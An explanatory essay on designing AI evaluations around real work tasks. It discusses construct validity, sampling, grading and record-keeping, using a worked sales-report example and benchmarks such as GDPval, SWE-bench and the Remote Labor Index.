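# Design criteria for AI evaluations built on real tasks and verifiable outcomes

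## What does it take for an AI evaluation to measure valued work?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do by giving it something to respond to and judging the response. A benchmark is an evaluation in a fixed form that others can repeat, with a set of test items, a scoring rule and usually a public ranking. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers use the scores to choose between models. Regulators rely on them too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) observes that the scores mostly reach the public through press releases and company blog posts, where developers choose which results to highlight.

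Many of the best-known benchmarks are exams, whose questions each have one right answer that a few lines of code can check. Paid work usually produces something that another person will use, such as a spreadsheet, a code change or a draft contract, and many different versions would be acceptable. Some newer evaluations give AI systems this kind of work, including OpenAI's GDPval, which draws on the jobs of professionals, and the Remote Labor Index, which draws on freelance projects. A realistic-looking test can still give a misleading score, and building one is the easiest way to see how.

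### A sales report becomes a test

Suppose a company sells kitchen equipment in four regions. Every quarter, an analyst turns an export of all orders, a sheet of sales targets and a few emails from regional managers into a workbook of totals and a two-page memo on what changed and why. The job takes nine hours. The sales director uses the memo to decide where to move staff.

Suppose someone wants to test whether an AI system could do this. They could write exam questions, such as asking for the percentage increase when northern revenue goes from 2.0 to 2.3 million dollars, and could produce and mark thousands of them for almost nothing. But a system could answer every question correctly and still give the director a useless report, because the questions leave out the hard parts of the task. The system would also have to notice that the export lists returned goods as separate negative lines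 and that one large order is in the wrong quarter, then decide which of the thirty figures that changed, perhaps four, deserve a sentence.

The other option is to give the AI the job itself. The test is then made up of tasks, each consisting of an instruction, the materials for it and a way to judge the result. This one is a real task because the analyst did the work for the director, not for a test. If an expert, a program or an AI model had invented the company and its orders, it would be a synthetic task. The workbook and memo are the deliverable, the finished product that the task calls for. The analyst's version can serve as a reference solution, a known good deliverable to compare against.

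The grader is whatever decides the score. It might be a program that compares cells with the analyst's workbook, a sales manager who reads both files, or a second AI model. A manager or model normally works from a rubric, a list of separate criteria such as "returns are subtracted from revenue" or "the memo names both regions that missed their target".

A language model by itself only produces text, so the test also needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, files, memory and limits on time or money. If the harness cannot recalculate a spreadsheet, the model may fail for reasons that have little to do with its skill at analysis. Each run can leave a trace, a step-by-step record of messages, tool calls, outputs, costs and changes to files. If the model writes in the memo that "seasonal demand" caused a bad quarter, the trace shows whether it opened the figures for earlier years.

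### From a score to a claim about work

Suppose the tester collects 40 of these reports from different companies, and a model's deliverables pass on 28, for a score of 70%. Analysts finished those reports long ago, so nobody needs them done again. People want to know whether the model can do this kind of reporting in general, and then whether a sales department would be better off using it, but the score alone doesn't establish either.

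Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Salaudeen and colleagues separate a criterion, which a tester can measure directly (accuracy on the questions in one algebra textbook), from a construct, which a tester can only approach through proxies (mathematical reasoning). A claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Anka Reuel gave an example from late 2025 using GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A developer might claim graduate-level reasoning from a GPQA score, while from the same score one customer might hope for help with school homework and another might expect a finished research paper. *Quantifying construct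 validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an Oxford thesis, describes a widespread habit of reporting scores as if they were capabilities.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the logic in one line:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the additional assumptions, and I is the inference somebody wants to draw. The four recommended steps are to state the inference precisely, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each one, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

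Even the modest inference, from these 40 reports to other reports of the same kind, needs assumptions. The score gives the average error on the test items,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the model, n the number of items and ℓ the penalty on each item. With a penalty of 1 for a failed report and 0 for a pass, R̂ is 12/40, or 0.30. The quantity of interest is the expected error on a new item from the same population, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which R̂ is a fair estimate of R, and the sales test could violate every one of them:

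- The test items must be independent of the models. If the companies had posted their reports online, a model might have met them in training. This is contamination, and it also covers a model finding the answers during the test.
- The items must be independent draws from one population. Forty reports from clients of the same consultancy would share a template, and success on that template might not carry over to anyone else's books.
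- There must be enough items. With 28 passes out of 40, a rough 95% interval runs from 56% to 84%, so a rival model with 30 passes is not distinguishably better.

A score can also misrepresent ability in other ways. A grader can give a false pass, accepting an unacceptable report, or a false fail, rejecting a good one. A test can also reward a skill it wasn't meant to measure. If the grading program looks for total revenue in cell B4, the score partly measures how well the AI follows instructions about where to put the figure.

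Usefulness is harder to infer than ability. The tester put the managers' emails in the folder, but the analyst had to chase people for them. The model also could not ask the director a question. Usefulness depends on reliability too, because the director needs four reports a year. If every attempt is independent and equally hard, a 70% chance of success on a single attempt (written pass@1) becomes a 24% chance that four attempts all succeed (pass^4).

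Checking takes time as well. Suppose a colleague needs three hours to verify each AI report and catches every bad one, and the analyst then redoes the bad ones from scratch. The average human time per report is 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.7 hours, compared with nine hours to write one from scratch. If verification takes seven hours, the average rises to 9.7 hours and the company loses time, although the AI's score is still 70%.

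Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* cites a 2025 interview study by Hardy and colleagues. Everyone interviewed used benchmarks to compare models, but people in product and policy jobs often judged the benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions, even when their own organisation had built the benchmark for a specific task.

The sales test still has some value. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of an interpretation, and Salaudeen and colleagues take much the same view. On this view, a measurement that cannot support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. The 40 reports might, for example, justify the conclusion that the model usually gets the totals right when someone gives it clean files.

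### What reviewers found in existing benchmarks

Researchers criticized overly broad claims based on benchmarks before today's chatbots existed. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that any dataset is finite and specific, so it cannot represent ability in general. They compared benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to show everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

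*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. Each criterion was worth 0, 5, 10 or 15 points. MMLU, a multiple-choice test that developers often cited at the time, had the lowest average score, 5.5, while GPQA averaged 11.0. Developers reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the makers had neither repeated runs of the same model nor reported statistical uncertainty, and 17 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results.

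Most of those criteria concern documentation, code and maintenance. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out construct validity because judging it would take specialists in each field. For example, GPQA passes the 10-point mark they considered reasonably good, yet Reuel later doubted that it was a good indicator of graduate-level reasoning.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the validity of AI benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of six conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and an AI model, GPT-4o mini, screened out the clearly irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine expert reviewers divided the remaining 522 among themselves, kept 445 benchmarks, and answered 21 questions about each.

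About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness". About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on convenience sampling, meaning they took their items from whatever data was readily accessible, and another 27% did so in part. Only 17% used any random sampling. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle, so a score on it poorly predicts performance on large numbers. The sales test has a similar problem, since the companies willing to share their books are probably the ones with tidy books.

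Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% included evidence or an argument for their validity. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. In 81%, scoring relied at least partly on exact matching against a stored answer, which works much better for exam questions than for written work such as memos.

These percentages are somewhat uncertain because most articles had one main reviewer, and agreement was moderate on the 46 that two people reviewed separately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it describes academic practice well but is less informative about the work-based tests of 2025 and 2026.

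Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations. For the sales test they would mean roughly this:

- Define the phenomenon. "Sales reporting" includes cleaning data, calculating and explaining, and each part should get its own score.
- Measure only that. If a model saves the workbook in the wrong format, let it retry, and test its handling of formats separately.
- Make the items representative, for instance by drawing companies at random within each industry and size instead of taking volunteers.
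- Admit the limits of reused data. If half the reports come from an older test, show how scores on the old and new halves compare.
- Prepare for contamination by holding some reports back and checking whether the others already circulate in common training data.
- Use statistics: report intervals, and justify the choice of 40.
- Analyse the errors. If most failures come from misread date formats, the test is largely a test of date formats.
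- Justify the validity of the whole thing, including what it leaves out.

They don't expect any benchmark to meet every item on the list, and they ask makers to explain any they skip. Most items take little effort. The third is probably the hard one for work-based tests, because a company chosen at random can refuse to share its accounts.

### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, has written a new book on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his current view of benchmarking as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt accepts all the usual criticisms, including gaming, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world, and asks why benchmarks drove progress anyway. Machine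 learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and competed over them for years, although statisticians advise keeping test sets locked away.

Hardt argues that model rankings replicate across datasets, while absolute scores do not. Popular image models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on ImageNet, a far bigger collection, and the ImageNet order carries over to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could make it except in size. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. Accuracy figures fail to carry over even between similar datasets. In the clearest case, which Koyejo cites, Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set in 2019, and accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points while the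 order of the models barely changed.

Even the rankings are in doubt for language models. They train on huge scrapes of the web, so outsiders don't know how well each one has been prepared for a given test, and a worse model may score higher because its training covered more of what the test requires. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data before testing. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this with a method that needs no such data. Models ranked quite differently on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, but the two rankings became much more similar after equal preparation.

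Some problems remain even when models are equally prepared. Benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking behave like voting systems, and adding a few weak models can reorder the leaders. As models overtake the people who judge them, testers also turn to AI graders, which favour their own output. Statistical corrections exist, but according to the Max Planck Institute essay, when the model under test is at least as good as its judge, the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

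Hardt's essay does not discuss construct validity, so any disagreement with that approach is mostly implicit. Hardt argues that a crude test can be scientifically useful if it ranks models correctly. Freiesleben and Zezulka would reply that a ranking is also an inference, and needs its own assumptions when applied beyond the original dataset. Koyejo offers a way to reconcile these views: a benchmark can serve as a compass, guiding developers toward improvements, or as a certificate that a system is ready for use. Developers who follow a bad compass lose a training cycle, while a bad certificate usually harms people who had no part in the measurement.

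The arithmetic of graders shows how far a compass can be trusted. Let p be the share of a model's reports that are truly acceptable, a the false pass rate and b the false fail rate. The observed score is then

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose the grader passes 20% of unacceptable reports (a = 0.2) and rejects 10% of acceptable ones (b = 0.1). A model whose reports are acceptable half the time scores 55%, and one whose reports are acceptable a fifth of the time scores 34%. The models are ranked correctly, although the weaker model's score is well above its true rate of 20%. Now suppose the weaker model's bad reports are unusually persuasive, and the grader passes 60% of them. Its score rises to 66%, which puts it ahead of the stronger model.

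So rankings are robust to errors that affect all models alike but vulnerable to errors that favour one of them. A ranking may be enough for a director choosing between two systems, but one who wants to stop checking the reports needs to know how good they are. Most questions about valued work seem to be of this second kind, and the validity approach, though slow, looks hard to avoid in answering them.

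### Source, check and record

The tester still has to settle where the reports come from, how to check the results and what to keep.

Using the analyst's actual report preserves the misdated order and the odd treatment of returns, which nobody would have thought to invent. But the tester has to negotiate with the company, remove customer names, and write an instruction, because the director expects the report each quarter without asking for it. With an invented company, the tester avoids the legal trouble and can publish the files, plant errors with known answers, and make a hundred versions, but the test will contain only the problems the tester imagined. An AI model could produce new versions with even less effort, and nearly half of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used synthetic examples to increase their size. Someone would have to check that the results still resemble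 a company's books.

The options for checking differ mainly in cost and in how much of the deliverable they cover.

| Check | What the tester gains | What the tester loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A program compares 25 key figures with the analyst's workbook | Almost no cost per run, and the same verdict every time | Any judgement of the memo; correct figures in unexpected cells fail |
| An AI model marks both files against a rubric | Coverage of the memo at large scale | Certainty, until people have compared its verdicts with their own |
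| A sales manager marks both files against the rubric | An eye for mistakes that matter in the trade | About an hour of paid time per report; managers also disagree |
| The director picks blind between the AI's report and the analyst's | A judgement close to a real decision | Any sign of whether either report is good enough |

The tester could keep only the scores, which is easy and leaks no company data, but nobody could later tell whether the model did the work itself or found the analyst's finished workbook in a forgotten folder. Keeping the deliverables would allow them to be marked again under a better rubric. Keeping full traces would show whether the model used the finished workbook, but the tester would have to store long logs full of company data and find someone to read them.

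Every test built on real work faces these three design questions: the source of its tasks, the cost of checking the results, and the record of each run. The answer to one limits the choices for the others. Real reports include open-ended memos, which need expensive readers. Six models with five attempts each at 40 reports produce 1,200 deliverables, which would take a sales manager about 1,200 hours to check. With a budget of 240 hours, the tester can grade only one attempt per model on each report and cannot measure reliability. Dropping the memo and having a program check the totals cuts the cost, but makes the test much more like an exam. Iranmanesh (2026) warns more generally that any dominant criterion favours what it can measure, and that the omissions are easy to overlook.

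The record also conflicts with the other two. Reading traces takes labour, and if an AI model reads them, the tester must validate that model as another grader. Publishing the traces lets outsiders verify the result, but the next generation of models may then train on the tasks and their solutions. Invented companies reduce that problem because the tester can replace them every quarter. A company that supplies its real orders will probably insist that the traces stay private, so outsiders won't be able to find out how the 28 passes came about.

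## How are test tasks taken from real work, and what is lost on the way?

The sales test above used 40 reports from whichever companies agreed to share them, so nobody could say what larger body of work the reports represented. A sampling frame is the list that statisticians draw a sample from. For a test of valued work, the frame is the set of jobs its makers want the score to apply to, such as digital work in the largest US industries or projects that clients buy from freelancers. Work drops out when the makers choose this frame, and again when they turn finished jobs into tasks that an AI system can attempt and a grader can mark.

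### Choosing the frame

OpenAI used US economic statistics to choose the occupations in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, and in each sector picked about five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. To decide which occupations were mostly digital, it used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks each occupation involves. The AI model GPT-4o labelled every listed task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, with more weight on the tasks that O*NET rates as relevant, important and frequent. The 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, and OpenAI has published the instructions and files for 220 of them, five per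 occupation.

Giving every occupation the same number of tasks has a side effect. An overall score is a weighted average,

S = Σ wₒpₒ

where pₒ is the success rate in occupation o and wₒ is that occupation's weight. With equal numbers of tasks, every weight is 1/44. Suppose there were only two occupations, one earning $300 billion a year, in which a model succeeds 30% of the time, and one earning $30 billion, in which it succeeds 80% of the time. Equal weights give a score of 55%, while weights based on wages give about 35%. So economic size decides which occupations enter GDPval and then plays no further part in the score. Anyone who reads the score as a share of the economy has to redo the weighting.

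Coverage within the occupations also depends on how finely the work is divided. The published GDPval tasks touch 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities, but only 208 (14%) of the 1,470 specific occupational tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, decided against using O*NET for their own test partly because broad activities are easy to cover. They point out that even its most detailed list of activities includes "Retrieve information from electronic sources", which almost any office job would satisfy.

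Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, also used O*NET to build Agents' Last Exam, but they aimed for breadth and ignored economic size. They had GPT-4o mini screen 1,016 O*NET entries for work that people do through software, which left 117 occupation codes. The team grouped these into 51 subdomains by field, method and type of product, then added four for newer kinds of work missing from the official 2018 classification of occupations. Each of the 55 subdomains has at least one task. By the team's own mapping, GDPval covers 16 of them and the Remote Labor Index covers 14.

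Some of that gap comes from the choice of taxonomy. Sun and colleagues defined the subdomains themselves, and an AI-assisted classifier assigned the older benchmarks to them. Coverage can also be thin. The part of the public test that they designed to span the whole taxonomy has 55 tasks for 55 subdomains, so one awkward task can decide how well a model appears to do in an entire subdomain.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that publishes a newsletter on chips and AI, thinks both approaches start in the wrong place. In November 2026 it released GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 domains, made with 14 specialised data suppliers. The domains include chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law, quantitative trading and research on self-improving AI. GDPx deliberately leaves out government and real estate. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that AI's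 impact is very uneven across the economy and will become more so. Many jobs already can't justify the price of a frontier model, so a test that tracks frontier models should concentrate on the work where those models matter most.

The argument is good for that purpose. If a cheap model already writes adequate property listings, adding more listings to the test won't help separate two expensive models, and somebody still has to mark them. The best model on GDPx's release day scored 12%, which leaves plenty of room to tell later models apart.

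Choosing domains by expected impact requires a forecast, and the test results can't show that the forecast was wrong. If AI transformed property management next year, GDPx scores would not show it. Much of GDPx also covers subjects that matter greatly to AI laboratories but employ few people elsewhere. Patwardhan and colleagues, by contrast, wanted a broad test because they hoped to include areas where people are only starting to adopt AI. An investor comparing the two leading models would probably learn more from GDPx, and a labour ministry from one of the broader tests. But the ministry couldn't use either kind of test to estimate how much work AI can do, because neither set of tasks is a random sample of work.

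### Mining code repositories

Software was the first field to supply real tasks in large numbers, because programmers already keep the necessary records. A public code repository usually contains the request, the code as it stood at the time, the fix, and tests that show whether the fix works. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues used these records for *SWE-bench* (2024), and their procedure had three main steps:

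1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub.
2. They kept a pull request only if the project had accepted it, it resolved an issue (a written report of a bug or a missing feature), and it changed the project's tests.
3. They ran those tests on the code with and without the fix, and kept the case only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it.

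This left 2,294 tasks, between 2% and 3% of the starting pool. The AI receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write its own change. The benchmark then checks the result by running tests against the modified repository, as *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes.

Nobody had to write the tasks, ask a company for its files or design a marking scheme. But the second step excludes any work that left no issue or no changed tests. That rules out much of what a programmer does in a week, such as deciding what to build, reviewing a colleague's code, or rearranging a program to make the next change easier. All 12 projects are open source and written in the same language, and more than a third of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

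SWE-bench reproduced the issue texts faithfully, but many of them did not contain enough information to do the task. People wrote them for colleagues who knew the project and could reply with questions, and the AI did not receive those replies. In 2024, developers hired by OpenAI screened a sample of the issues and flagged 38% as underspecified. OpenAI then released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed the screening, which became more widely used than the original.

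SWE-Lancer, which Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, added a price to each task. The software company Expensify publishes its code and offers many of its fixes and features as paid jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork. The OpenAI team turned 1,488 of these jobs, worth $1 million in total, into tasks. In some the AI writes the code, and in the others it acts as the manager and chooses between proposals that freelancers had submitted. Its choice is marked correct if it matches the real manager's. For the coding tasks, the team paid engineers to write new tests that operate the finished program as a user would.

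Individual jobs paid from $50 to $32,000, so a model's score can be given in dollars as well as a percentage. These prices are better evidence of value than an expert's guess, since Expensify paid them. But they come from one company's work on one product, and cover only the tasks it could describe well enough to advertise. The AI also could not ask about an unclear description, as a freelancer could.

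### Buying finished projects

The Remote Labor Index extends the freelance approach to many kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it from Upwork's list of 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues removed every category that failed any of their conditions. One person had to be able to do the work remotely, without contact with the client or access to the client's live systems. The result had to be immediately judgeable, which ruled out search engine optimisation, for example. Reviewers also had to be able to open it in a web-based viewer, which ruled out mobile and desktop apps. The paper lists the number of remaining categories as 43 in the main text and 45 in an appendix.

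The team then posted a job advertisement in each remaining category, offering to buy samples of past work. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had done an average of 89 earlier jobs on the platform and supplied 550 projects. The final test has 240 projects in 23 categories, but some of these came from elsewhere, so fewer than four in ten of the purchased projects seem to have made it into the test. The advertisements yielded 207 projects, another 33 came from people whose work the team had found online and who gave permission, and 7 came from a search for rarer kinds of work that included some made to order. These add up to 247, so a few were presumably dropped in the last round of review.

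Each project has a brief, a folder of input files, and the deliverable that the professional produced. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows several. In one, the client owned an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone and wanted to see it with a marquise-cut stone. The inputs are a reference photo and a table of specifications, and the deliverable is a 3D model of the new ring with realistic images of it in rose gold and yellow gold. In another, the freelancer had to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company to accompany a recorded voiceover, which was the only input.

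To clean the projects, the team rewrote each brief under three headings (work description, provided material, deliverables), keeping the client's wording where they could. They blurred clients' faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones. If an input file was missing or too blurry, they asked the freelancer for a usable one. In a few cases the professional's deliverable contained extras that were not in the cleaned brief, so the team instructed evaluators in notes to ignore them. The cleaned projects are still close to the original jobs but tidier than what the freelancers received.

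The exclusions affect the score more than the cleaning does. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already complete many of those projects, so including them would have provided little information. That makes sense for a test meant to show progress, but it means the index can't be used to estimate how much freelance work AI can do. Suppose writing were a tenth of all freelance work and AI could handle 80% of it. If AI could also automate 2.5% of everything else, which was the best result at the index's launch, the overall rate would be about 10%.

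The index also has a smaller share of software work than the market does. Mazeika and colleagues compared its mix of work with Upwork's list of categories, and they acknowledge that actual jobs on the platform lean further towards software than the list does. Since AI is relatively good at software, this probably also lowers the score. The index matches the market better on length, as its average project takes about as long as the average job in a sample of 275 that the team took from 60 freelancers' histories.

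### Converting projects into checkable workflows

Agents' Last Exam also starts from finished projects, but its makers wanted programs to do the marking wherever possible. That requirement affects which projects they accept and what they turn them into. A project passes through five stages:

1. An advisory committee helps to find specialists who do complex work with professional software.
2. A specialist uploads a past project that took days or weeks. AI tools on the website help to refine the proposal until it has a description, input files, the software to use, the expected deliverable and a way to score it.
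3. Reviewers accept the proposal or send it back for revision, much as they would a conference paper.
4. Engineers install the software on a virtual machine, write the scoring program and try the task themselves. If something is missing, the task goes back to the specialist.
5. A committee of experts checks that the reference solution is right, that the scoring is neither too strict nor too lenient, and that the materials contain enough information to finish the job.

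Sun and colleagues give examples of what their three admission rules keep out.

| Rule | Unsuitable | Suitable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match professional practice | Turning a 2D blueprint into a 3D building model in AutoCAD | The same job in SolidWorks or Rhino, which they say architects would normally use |
| Be a whole piece of work | Applying a colour filter to a video | Moving a running cheetah from one video into another, which requires tracking, cutting out, compositing and colour matching |
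| Have a checkable result | Designing a role-playing game with monsters | Rebuilding an existing game so that its maps, characters and events match the original |

The third row shows what a task can lose when it is made easy to mark. Rebuilding a game accurately is easier to check than designing one, because someone else has already made the creative decisions, such as what would be fun. In a manufacturing task, the AI receives a simulation project for an injection mould, a file of settings and an empty results form. It has to run the simulation and fill in the pressures, forces and times, and it gets credit for numbers within 1% of the reference. An engineer would run the simulation to decide whether to change the mould or the process, but this task, like the game one, leaves the decision out.

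Sun and colleagues count 1,490 task instances, of which 323 were still waiting for final checks. An instance is one case with its own inputs, and several instances can share a workflow. For example, 18 instances each require machine-tool instructions for a different workpiece, and all use the same scoring function. We learn less from them than we would from 18 unrelated jobs.

Outside specialists submitted 960 of the instances, and the team commissioned the other 530. Sun and colleagues write that every task comes from a project that a practitioner had completed. That may be true of the commissioned tasks, but "commissioned" could also mean that some were created for the test. Most of the institutions listed beside the contributors' names are universities, so the test may reflect how researchers use professional software better than how companies use it.

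### Are GDPval's tasks real work?

OpenAI and outside reviewers describe the origin of GDPval's tasks differently. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI write that each task is "constructed based on actual work product created by an expert professional". In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (February 2026), Brand and Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compare GDPval with two other tests. They list GDPval's tasks as "devised by experts" and treat only the Remote Labor Index as a collection of real projects.

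The GDPval paper's description of its tasks could fit both real and synthetic ones. In the section on recruitment, Patwardhan and colleagues explain that they hired professionals "to create realistic tasks based on their professional work experience". One professional might have taken an old spreadsheet, changed the names and written an instruction to go with it, which would be a real task. Another might have remembered a kind of request that came up every month and built a fresh example, which would be a synthetic task by a well-informed author. The paper doesn't report how many tasks are of each kind.

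Brand and Burnham quote a sales manager with more than 25 years of experience, who said that all the tasks were based on real ones and came with real-world data. But the names of private individuals in the tasks are fictitious, and some of the pictures and videos show people generated by AI. Brand and Burnham also mention a published task in which the supervisor of a private investigation firm has to write up an insurance claim from two field reports and some AI-generated images. The case may follow a real one closely, but at least part of the evidence was made for the test.

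So Epoch's description is safer for the collection as a whole, although "devised" may be too strong for some of the tasks. The difference affects how we know that the work is realistic. Clients had paid for most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so we know somebody wanted the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the dollar values in GDPval by multiplying the hours a task takes by the median wage in the occupation.

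GDPval relies on expert judgement to make its tasks realistic. The task writers have 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, including one by somebody in the same occupation who checked that a colleague could complete it with the materials supplied. Reviewers rated the tasks' representativeness at 4.4 out of 5. This is some evidence of realism, but most of the reviewers came from the same group that wrote the tasks, and they were assessing whether a task looked typical. Their ratings don't show whether the full set has the same mixture of routine and awkward jobs as a real working month.

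### What packaging removes

Experts in banking, consulting and law invented the tasks in APEX-Agents, the third test Brand and Burnham compare. The comparison shows how much of the surrounding work each test keeps.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin of the tasks, according to Epoch AI | Real freelance projects | Devised by experts | Devised by experts, then made harder for models |
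| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |

All three evaluations give the AI one set of instructions and collect one set of results, whereas real clients change their minds, answer questions and comment on drafts. The Remote Labor Index even tells agents not to ask questions. In the ring project, a jeweller might have first sent the client a sketch to ask about the setting, and the reply could have saved hours of modelling the wrong thing.

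To test how much this kind of help with context matters, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI rewrote GDPval's instructions to leave out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The new versions averaged 42% of the original length. Human graders found that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, performed worse with them, mostly because it had trouble working out the missing context. The experiment used only one model, now more than a year old, so the size of the drop may be quite different today. But it shows that explaining the job well can make a test easier, even if the job itself stays the same.

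Professionals who graded GDPval rated 89% of the instructions about as clear as they would expect in real life. This is hard to reconcile with Patwardhan and colleagues' remark that finding out what to work on often takes effort. Perhaps the graders were thinking of how a good manager would hand over a task, but much office work, such as the quarterly sales report, is never handed over that way.

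Irrelevant material is lost too. A GDPval task comes with about two reference files on average, and at least half of the tasks have no more than one. The analyst's real folder would also hold last quarter's export, three drafts of the memo and a misplaced spreadsheet. Picking the right file is a small part of the job, but picking the wrong one can spoil the result. APEX-Agents includes clutter in its invented file systems for this reason. Brand and Burnham think clean folders are more realistic for freelancers, who normally get only the files a client chooses to send.

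None of the three tests includes much of what an employee would know about the company, such as that it avoids fixed-price contracts, or that the regional manager who supplied the figures tends to round up. This knowledge is hard to include in a test because people rarely write it down and may not realise they are using it. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, as well as work that involves personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. These limits are sensible for a first version, but together they exclude a large part of office work.

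Removing private data can make a task easier than the original job. Swapping one company name for another does little harm, but removing customers' details can also remove the misspelt addresses and duplicate accounts that made the job slow. Brand and Burnham suspect that cleaning simplifies the data. Privacy can also keep whole fields of work out of a test. The Remote Labor Index left out most legal categories because of personal information.

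These losses can raise or lower scores. Clean folders and full instructions make tasks easier. But without a client to answer questions, the AI has to guess where a professional would have asked, and a reasonable guess can still fail if it differs from the reference solution. Requiring work to be easy to display or check can also shift scores either way, depending on whether AI is better or worse at the work this excludes. The evidence doesn't provide a standard discount to apply to benchmark scores.

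The average times also need to be read with care. The Remote Labor Index average of 29 hours is based on freelancers' own reports, which are missing for 16% of the projects, and a few very long jobs raise it. The median is 11.5 hours. For GDPval, Brand and Burnham write that experts completed the tasks to establish the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues write that the person submitting each task reported how long it takes in real life and other experts in the occupation checked the figure. Their text gives an average of 7 hours, but their summary tables give 8.6 hours for the full set and 9.5 for the published tasks, with medians of 4 and 5. Judging by the medians, a typical Remote Labor Index project takes two to three times as long as a typical GDPval task, rather than four times as the averages of 29 and 7 hours suggest.

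Tasks that take people longer aren't necessarily more valuable or harder for AI. Clients paid about $600 on average for the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and Brand and Burnham note that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by the hours they had taken a person, the newer models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours went up. Models finish some digital art and coding tasks in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Hours should probably be used only to describe how much human work a task represents.

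### Permission, confidentiality and pay

SWE-bench could take its tasks from public repositories without asking permission. Almost all other test makers need permission, and the person who did the work may not be entitled to give it. Mazeika and colleagues accepted a project only if the freelancer explicitly confirmed that they had the right to sell it. They also removed personal information and replaced copyrighted logos and names. These safeguards rely mainly on the freelancer's word. A client who paid for a floor plan of their flat might be surprised to find it in an AI test, even with the address changed.

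Freelancers received $15 to $200 per sample. The average was $41, about a fifteenth of the average price of the original projects. That gap is less harsh because the freelancers had already been paid once and were selling a copy. At $41 each, the 550 projects would have cost around $23,000, which is cheap for a collection of this kind. But the low price may have influenced which projects people offered. Someone with a sensitive or unusually good project had little reason to look for the files, check the contract and answer follow-up questions for $41.

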